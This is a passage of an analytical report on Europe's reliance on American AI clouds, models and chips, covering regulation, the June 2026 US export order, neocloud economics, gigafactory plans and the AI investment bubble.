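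Microsoft's deal with Inflection came closer to an ordinary takeover. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and both the Commission and the British authority considered the deal a merger. The British authority cleared it because it saw no serious harm to competition. Inflection's sales were too small for an automatic EU review, so seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal. They withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff published a report in January 2025 warning that AI partnerships could make it harder for start-ups to change cloud provider and give cloud companies access to sensitive information. Later that year, SOMO wrote in its findings that no authority had yet intervened against Big Tech's role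 in the AI market.

Saari's 2024 proposal to extend merger rules to deals that are effectively takeovers would cover the Inflection deal but not DeepL, which only became an AWS customer. SOMO goes further and wants authorities to assess a company's investments together as a possible strategy, make it easy to switch between clouds, and either regulate the dominant clouds like utilities or separate them from their owners' other businesses. Hendrix's *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru* (2026) quotes the economist Sumit Sharma, who wants antitrust action against deals that exchange cloud computing for shares.

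In the podcast debate, Kaltheuner also questioned whether the same companies should be allowed to run clouds, offer models and sell applications. She was speaking for herself, and said that the recommendations in the series were still being written. A ban on combining these businesses would help Lovable, because its suppliers could no longer copy its product. DeepL would still want the cloud with the most data centres in the most countries, whoever owned it. Easier switching would let DeepL leave if a comparable alternative appeared, but Kaltheuner and Saari concede that even perfect technical compatibility would not always make leaving feasible. These remedies are better suited to stopping a supplier from abusing its position than to replacing it, since none would by itself create a European company able to do what AWS does for DeepL.

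### The US order of June 2026

While Kaltheuner and Saari were publishing their series, the US government showed how suddenly people who depend on American AI models can lose access to them. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a letter requiring the company to obtain an export licence before giving foreign nationals access, even its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

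The US government cited national security. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen the method used to find only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The order lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. Aktan (2026), in *US lifts export controls on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*, reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

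The practical damage to a company like Lovable was probably small, since it could keep using older Claude models or Google's. The precedent matters more, because the US government showed that it could withdraw a commercial model from foreign customers within hours without explaining its reasons in any detail.

### Whether Europe should build its own models

The order came one day after the publication of *Europe 2031*, which imagined the United States rationing access to advanced AI in 2029. By the scenario's figures, Europe controls 5 per cent of the world's AI computing and the United States 80. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote it, told Science|Business that, on language models, Europe should assume "by default, we have lost that competition". *Europe 2031* therefore recommends building data centres in Europe with American providers, under European jurisdiction and in return for guaranteed access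 to the best models, rather than building rival models. Negele reasons that a government with physical access to the data centres could threaten to shut them down if Washington restricted the models.

Kaltheuner, writing without Saari, objects that Europe would spend a great deal on computing power and still depend on American companies for it. She calculates that the scenario's target, 15 per cent of the world's AI computing by 2031, means going from about 2 gigawatts to 55. That would use more electricity in a year than Germany did in 2024. The American companies would want tax breaks and looser environmental rules, and the data centres would mostly run American models. She also doubts the guarantees, because a promise of access is worth little once Washington has a strong reason to break it.

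She is less fair when she says that the scenario refutes itself by having the US cut Europe's computing in 2029. In that story Europe has not followed the recommended plan, so the cut doesn't test it. She also treats it as an open question whether models will keep improving, but their rapid progress during 2026 has weakened that doubt. Her point about guarantees doesn't depend on the doubt. If anything, Washington gains more from deciding who gets the models as they become more useful. Negele's threat also has a weakness, because a European government that shut down the data centres would cut off the European companies using them.

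Others called for European models. Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Dependence Day?*, a note from a French advisory body on AI and digital policy, said that France and Europe must build their own capabilities in frontier AI research. Stasenko and Langlais (2026) of Pleias, a small French developer of open models, made the more detailed case in *EU AI*. They call the idea that Europe could prosper on applications alone "a comfortable lie" and think that Europe's main shortage is know-how, which money can't quickly replace. Labs now use their existing models to prepare data and training exercises for the next ones, so a team that stops building models soon falls behind.

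In *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, however, Pleias's chief executive, Stasenko, proposes many open models for particular languages and fields instead of a European copy of OpenAI. The models would be trained on public computers. Anyone could use and modify them, but would have to keep the modified versions open. Companies that sold access would return part of the revenue to pay for the next round of training. Stasenko acknowledges that nothing like this exists at full scale.

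Kaltheuner and Saari agree with Pleias on much, including the criticism of the application layer, but DeepL shows why they think models are not enough. DeepL had its own models and years of know-how, which an order like the one of 12 June could not have taken away, but it still moved part of its service to Amazon. A European lab that followed Pleias's advice would be safer from suddenly losing access to American models, but if it found customers worldwide, it would face the same decision as DeepL about where to run its own models.

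## Would more European computing capacity reduce the dependence?

More data centres in Europe would help a company like DeepL only if providers other than Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran them and could stay in business. Saari and Wu doubt that the market will produce this result. They argue in *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* that much of the new capacity is likely to serve the hyperscalers, even where European public money helped build it.

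### Handover blindness

Saari and Wu use "handover blindness" to describe a sequence in which a European developer trains a model on a supercomputer such as Leonardo, takes away the finished parameters, and then rents machines from a hyperscaler to run the model (inference), because public programmes have concentrated on training. Taxpayers pay for the training run, and the hyperscaler collects a fee whenever somebody uses the model. In *Political Economy of the Private AI*, the slides for a talk in Vienna, Saari (2026) expects inference to account for most of the future demand for computing and most of the value.

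Saari and Wu's account of the incentives is sound, but they don't trace any particular model from a public computer to an American cloud, so it's hard to know how often this happens. It also isn't inevitable, since Mistral is building its own data centres and the EU could open its public machines to inference.

European clouds could also take the work, at least for open-weight models. But Kaltheuner and Saari found that most of the models these clouds offered in June 2026 were old. The largest model at the German company IONOS was Llama 3.1 405B, which last led the field in mid-2024. France's Scaleway offered the most advanced model, which had been close to the leaders in late 2025. To run the biggest open models, a provider has to reserve expensive chips before it knows whether it will have customers, and outdated models give customers little reason to sign up. The supply of open models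 isn't secure either. Negele said in Jahangir's podcast debate that China had begun to restrict access to some of its models.

### The neoclouds and Nvidia

Saari and Wu studied 19 companies, none of them hyperscalers, that sell AI computing in the EU and its closest neighbours or plan to. Thirteen are neoclouds, and the other six are conventional cloud companies, such as OVHcloud and Hetzner, that have added AI chips. Saari and Wu chose them for their market share, recent announcements and prominence in policy debates, and collected public data on them in November 2025. They call the work exploratory and warn against reading it as a full picture of the market. Five of the 13 neoclouds have their headquarters outside the EU, including the American company CoreWeave, the world's largest neocloud.

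Some of these providers specialise in customers with strict rules, such as hospitals and defence companies. Others add software and support, look for large industrial partners, or run marketplaces for spare chips. Price is a large part of their appeal. Saari and Wu cite the Uptime Institute's finding that a machine with Nvidia's H100 chips cost $98 an hour on average from a hyperscaler and $34 from a neocloud.

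About 78 per cent of the 19 had a strategic partnership with Nvidia. The percentage alone doesn't mean much, because Nvidia leads the market and a partnership can be anything from early access to chips to an investment. Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave are more revealing. Nvidia finances CoreWeave and has promised to buy any capacity it can't sell. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and uses them as collateral to buy more. Kaltheuner and Saari attribute this to Nvidia's need for other buyers, since its biggest customers, including Google and Amazon, now design their own chips.

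Nvidia's interests still differ from those of the neoclouds. Nvidia wants to launch a new product every 12 to 18 months, while a neocloud needs its old chips to earn money for years. In May 2025 Nvidia launched DGX Cloud Lepton, a platform where customers can rent chips from many providers. The platform brings in customers for the providers but makes the providers interchangeable, which lowers their margins.

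Saari and Wu consider it "only a slight exaggeration" to say that Europe is exchanging its dependence on American clouds for dependence on Nvidia. Dependence on Nvidia is less serious, though, because a French provider that owns its chips could keep running them if Nvidia stopped deliveries, whereas a company that rents from Amazon could lose its service the same day. The exchange would be worth making if the neoclouds could survive.

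### The cost of idle chips

Neoclouds' survival depends largely on keeping their chips busy. Saari and Wu use the example of a $40,000 chip that becomes obsolete in two years. The calculations that follow are this report's own. Two years is 17,520 hours, so the chip costs about $2.28 an hour if it is rented constantly, before power and staff. A standard H100 machine has eight chips, so the neocloud price of $34 an hour is $4.25 per chip. At that price, the owner would need to rent out the chip about 54 per cent of the time just to recover the purchase price.

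Saari and Wu write that the owner would need paying work "nearly 24/7" to break even. At a rental price of $4.25 an hour, that overstates the hours needed, although power, staff and interest all add to them and a fall in rental prices would add more. The result also depends heavily on the chip lasting only two years. Saari and Wu themselves give AI hardware a life of two to six years, and over four years a chip used half the time would cost only $2.28 per hour of use.

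Unlike a hyperscaler, a neocloud usually can't use idle chips for its own products, and it has often borrowed to buy its chips. It therefore looks for customers who will sign a "take-or-pay" contract, which commits them to pay for a fixed amount of computing for years whether they use it or not. Few companies apart from hyperscalers and the leading AI labs can make that commitment. The data centre company Equinix expects the market for AI computing outside the hyperscalers to reach only €12 billion by 2030.

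The neoclouds end up selling to the companies they were supposed to compete with. Saari and Wu cite figures from the writer Ed Zitron, according to which Microsoft's contracts and computing for OpenAI made up 62 to 77 per cent of CoreWeave's $5.25 billion revenue. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, three large neoclouds, would have had about $1 billion in combined revenue without Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Zitron is a fierce critic of the AI industry, and only Nebius is European, so these figures point to a risk in the business model more than they measure Europe's smaller providers.

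Owners of data centre buildings also prefer hyperscalers, because a long lease to a tenant with a strong credit rating helps them borrow more cheaply. Saari and Wu estimate from EU price data that hyperscalers pay about 25 per cent less for space than other wholesale customers and about 50 per cent less than retail ones. A neocloud therefore tends to pay more for its building as well as for its loans.

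### The Apto site near Milan

Saari and Wu's main example of public money caught up in these incentives is in Italy. On 12 May 2025 the European Investment Fund (EIF), part of the European Investment Bank group, and the Italian development bank CDP announced a €200 million investment in a data centre fund run by the asset manager PIMCO. Two days later Apto, a builder that PIMCO fully owns, announced a 300-megawatt data centre campus at Lacchiarella, near Milan, which would cost about €3.4 billion. Apto did not name the user. Saari and Wu asked Apto and both public investors who the user would be and how the €200 million was connected to the site, but got no answer before they finished writing.

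Saari and Wu infer that the user is probably an American hyperscaler. Investors in a site this large often want a main tenant to sign before they commit, and Saari and Wu know of no European company that could take so much capacity. Apto also says on its website that it specialises in data centres built to order for hyperscalers.

Saari and Wu consider other explanations. The timing of the two announcements could be a coincidence, PIMCO might be willing to build before finding tenants, or Apto might be using a general design that would suit several smaller customers. They think these explanations are unlikely but concede that they can't rule them out. The EIF later sent them what they call "limited information", and Saari and Kaltheuner returned to the case in issue 16 of the newsletter.

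The inference is reasonable, but the evidence in the study supports no more than "probably". The study's summary nonetheless refers to the financing of "a hyperscaler project in Italy", and in June Kaltheuner and Saari cited Apto as a case of a public initiative taking on a large AI company as its main client. The public money may also have had little influence on the project, since €200 million is about 6 per cent of the planned cost even if all of it went to Lacchiarella. A stronger complaint is that two public institutions promoted the investment as support for Europe's digital infrastructure while the public could not find out whose computers it might house.

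### Gigafactories and CADA

The Commission wants the gigafactories both to train the most advanced models and to give every company access to computing on that scale. Each would have about four times as many chips as an AI factory, according to EUbusiness. EU money would cover part of the risk to attract private investors. The original plan was for four to five sites at €20 billion, according to Open Future's *Steering AI Investment*.

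The programme has moved slowly. Applications for the money were delayed into 2026, and Mobile Europe's *Fiddling while Rome burns* contrasted this delay with the tens of billions hyperscalers were already spending. By June 2026, some bidders were threatening to pull out, according to Kaltheuner and Saari. Even so, the programme has become more ambitious. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November to discuss AI. Von der Leyen spoke there of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026).

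Even seven would be small by American standards. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the estimate Saari and Wu use, €30 billion would pay for well under one gigawatt, while Amazon plans 2.2 gigawatts at a single site in Indiana.

It is also unclear who would use the gigafactories. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose*, a study of demand, compares a gigafactory that relies on one or a few very large customers with one that serves many smaller ones. The first type suits training the most advanced models, but only leading AI labs have enough work to fill it, so the study recommends the second for Europe. *The AI Gigafactory*, a June 2026 report on the views of an expert panel, found that no panel member saw an attractive business case. Saari was on the panel, so this isn't independent support for him. Negele also says that European companies aren't building more computing capacity because they have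 no business model for it. He proposes letting American companies build it, which is the outcome Saari fears.

European AI companies share some of that fear. The European AI Forum (EAIF, 2026) called the gigafactories a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" in a letter to the Commission, but warned that the programme would lose credibility if non-European hyperscalers dominated the groups that build and run them.

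CADA will take longer. Before the Commission presented the law, ICLE, a US research centre critical of it, wrote that adoption was planned for the end of 2027. Saari and Wu's analysis applies most directly to the aim of tripling capacity. They cite one estimate that hyperscalers already rent 70 to 75 per cent of what large data centre landlords such as Equinix build. If Europe tripled its capacity and these shares stayed the same, the hyperscalers' capacity would triple too. Faster permits and easier access to land and power would help whoever builds the most.

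Kaltheuner and Saari add that CADA treats the cloud as one general product. A ministry that moves its email to a French provider gives that provider revenue, but no reason to buy AI chips. Reserving some public contracts for European companies could therefore strengthen ordinary cloud services but change little in AI computing.

The best argument for building computing capacity now is that Europe can't build it in the weeks after a foreign government cuts off access. After the US order of June, Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad (2026) argued in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* that Europe's choices will depend on the capacity it creates today. They are right, but their argument supports only capacity that Europeans could use in such an emergency. A data centre built to Microsoft's specifications and full of Microsoft's machines may not be usable then.

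Others would focus on applying AI instead. CSDS (2026) sees Europe's advantage in trusted AI applications for particular sectors. Stanciuc's *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (2026) reports that in September the EU's envoy for industrial AI told commissioners to use AI to raise productivity and not to chase American and Chinese models. But wide use also requires computing capacity. By the end of November the envoy was proposing that Europe have 15 per cent of the world's capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (November 2026). *Europe 2031* asks for the same share, with a deadline one year later.

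### Progress in AI and the bubble

Part of Saari and Wu's case rests on a forecast that went wrong. They expect model capabilities to "saturate", which would make training matter less and large public training centres partly a waste. Saari also wrote in May 2026, in *The AI bubble is already here* (The Progressive Post), that capabilities were beginning to plateau, but they kept improving. By September 2026, models had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), had himself predicted 32 per cent by the end of the year.

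With model capabilities still improving, the warning about wasted training centres is much weaker. The handover argument still holds, because people use better models more, and every use requires computing capacity. Progress may even make Europe's position harder. If capabilities had levelled off, open models on a Finnish server would soon have been as good as anything on Amazon's cloud. But while the best proprietary models keep improving, customers have a reason to choose the cloud providers that offer them. Continued improvement also makes it riskier for Europe to rely on smaller models and older chips, as Saari and Wu would like it to do.

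Saari's May essay is mainly about money. He argues that a bubble is a process rather than a single crash, and that this one is already changing the economy as large companies absorb struggling start-ups, chip makers fund their own customers, and governments prop up national champions. He also says customers willing to pay the full cost of AI are hard to find.

AI shares fell sharply that autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). The two-month decline fits Saari's description better than a sudden crash would, but he doesn't say what would show that there was no bubble, so almost any outcome fits it. A shortage of customers doesn't explain the fall well, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached a combined $100 billion in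 annualised revenue by July, by Todd's count. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reports that investors worried about financing, about returns on AI spending and about whether the US midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

Financing is the main worry for Europe's neoclouds. Because they borrow against their chips, nervous lenders can hurt them even when demand is strong. Hyperscalers can fall back on other profitable businesses, though Saari and Wu note that hyperscalers have also begun to raise outside money. Saari and Wu predict that consolidation will leave only a handful of European providers, and this prediction doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down.

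### What Saari and Wu would do instead

Saari and Wu would spend on power and grids before chips, because a grid connection stays useful even if demand for AI falls short. Power is also the main limit on new data centres, so putting it first needn't delay them much, but it would force an earlier debate about who pays. In Ireland, the regulator expects household energy prices to rise by 8 to 21 per cent over five years, largely because of data centres, while prices for data centres and other large users fall by 14 per cent. Saari and Wu also want governments to find out how much existing capacity stands idle. They cite research suggesting that up to two-thirds of the maximum capacity available in the Netherlands is reserved by companies but unused.

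They advise buying slightly older chips. They write that by building the data centres first and buying chips later, the EU "could reduce the cost tenfold", but they give no source or calculation. A tenfold reduction would require the $40,000 chip to sell for $4,000, which would take more than six and a half years if its price halved every two years. The saving would also apply only to the chips, so if they made up 60 per cent of a project's cost, a 90 per cent discount would reduce the total by 54 per cent. Older chips also do less work for the same electricity. Waiting could still save a significant amount of money, but a tenfold saving is not a sound basis for a budget.

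The advice is also hard to reconcile with their criticism of the gigafactories. They fault the bids for relying on H100 chips, which the asset manager Brookfield expects to be phased out by 2028, about when the first sites are due to open. But by then the H100s would be the kind of ageing chips they recommend. The two positions are compatible only if the public pays the price of an old chip. The fall in prices that would make this a bargain also threatens neoclouds that bought their chips new.

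Buying from several chip makers would reduce Nvidia's hold. Saari and Wu give Groq and Cerebras as examples, but elsewhere they list Groq among the potential competitors that Nvidia has in effect bought. They also mention stronger alternatives from Google, Amazon and AMD, but of these companies only AMD is not a hyperscaler.

Their most useful proposal is to pool demand and supply on a common platform, because it deals directly with idle chips. Universities and hospitals that need computing at different times could share chips that none of them could keep busy alone. In the example above, going from half use to constant use would halve the cost of each hour of chip use. The platform would have to be easy to use, since Saari told the gigafactory panel that start-up engineers care more about convenience than sovereignty. Saari and Wu also acknowledge that pooling chips from different makers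 is technically difficult, so a common platform could make it harder to buy from several suppliers.

Pooling can't create demand, and Saari and Wu warn governments against adopting AI just to fill data centres. If European users need less than Europe builds, the owners can leave the chips idle or rent them to American companies. Kaltheuner and Saari ended their June article by saying that policymakers faced "uncomfortable choices", and left discussion of those choices for the next part of the series. One of them is surely to build less at first, and only for European users who have already committed to pay.
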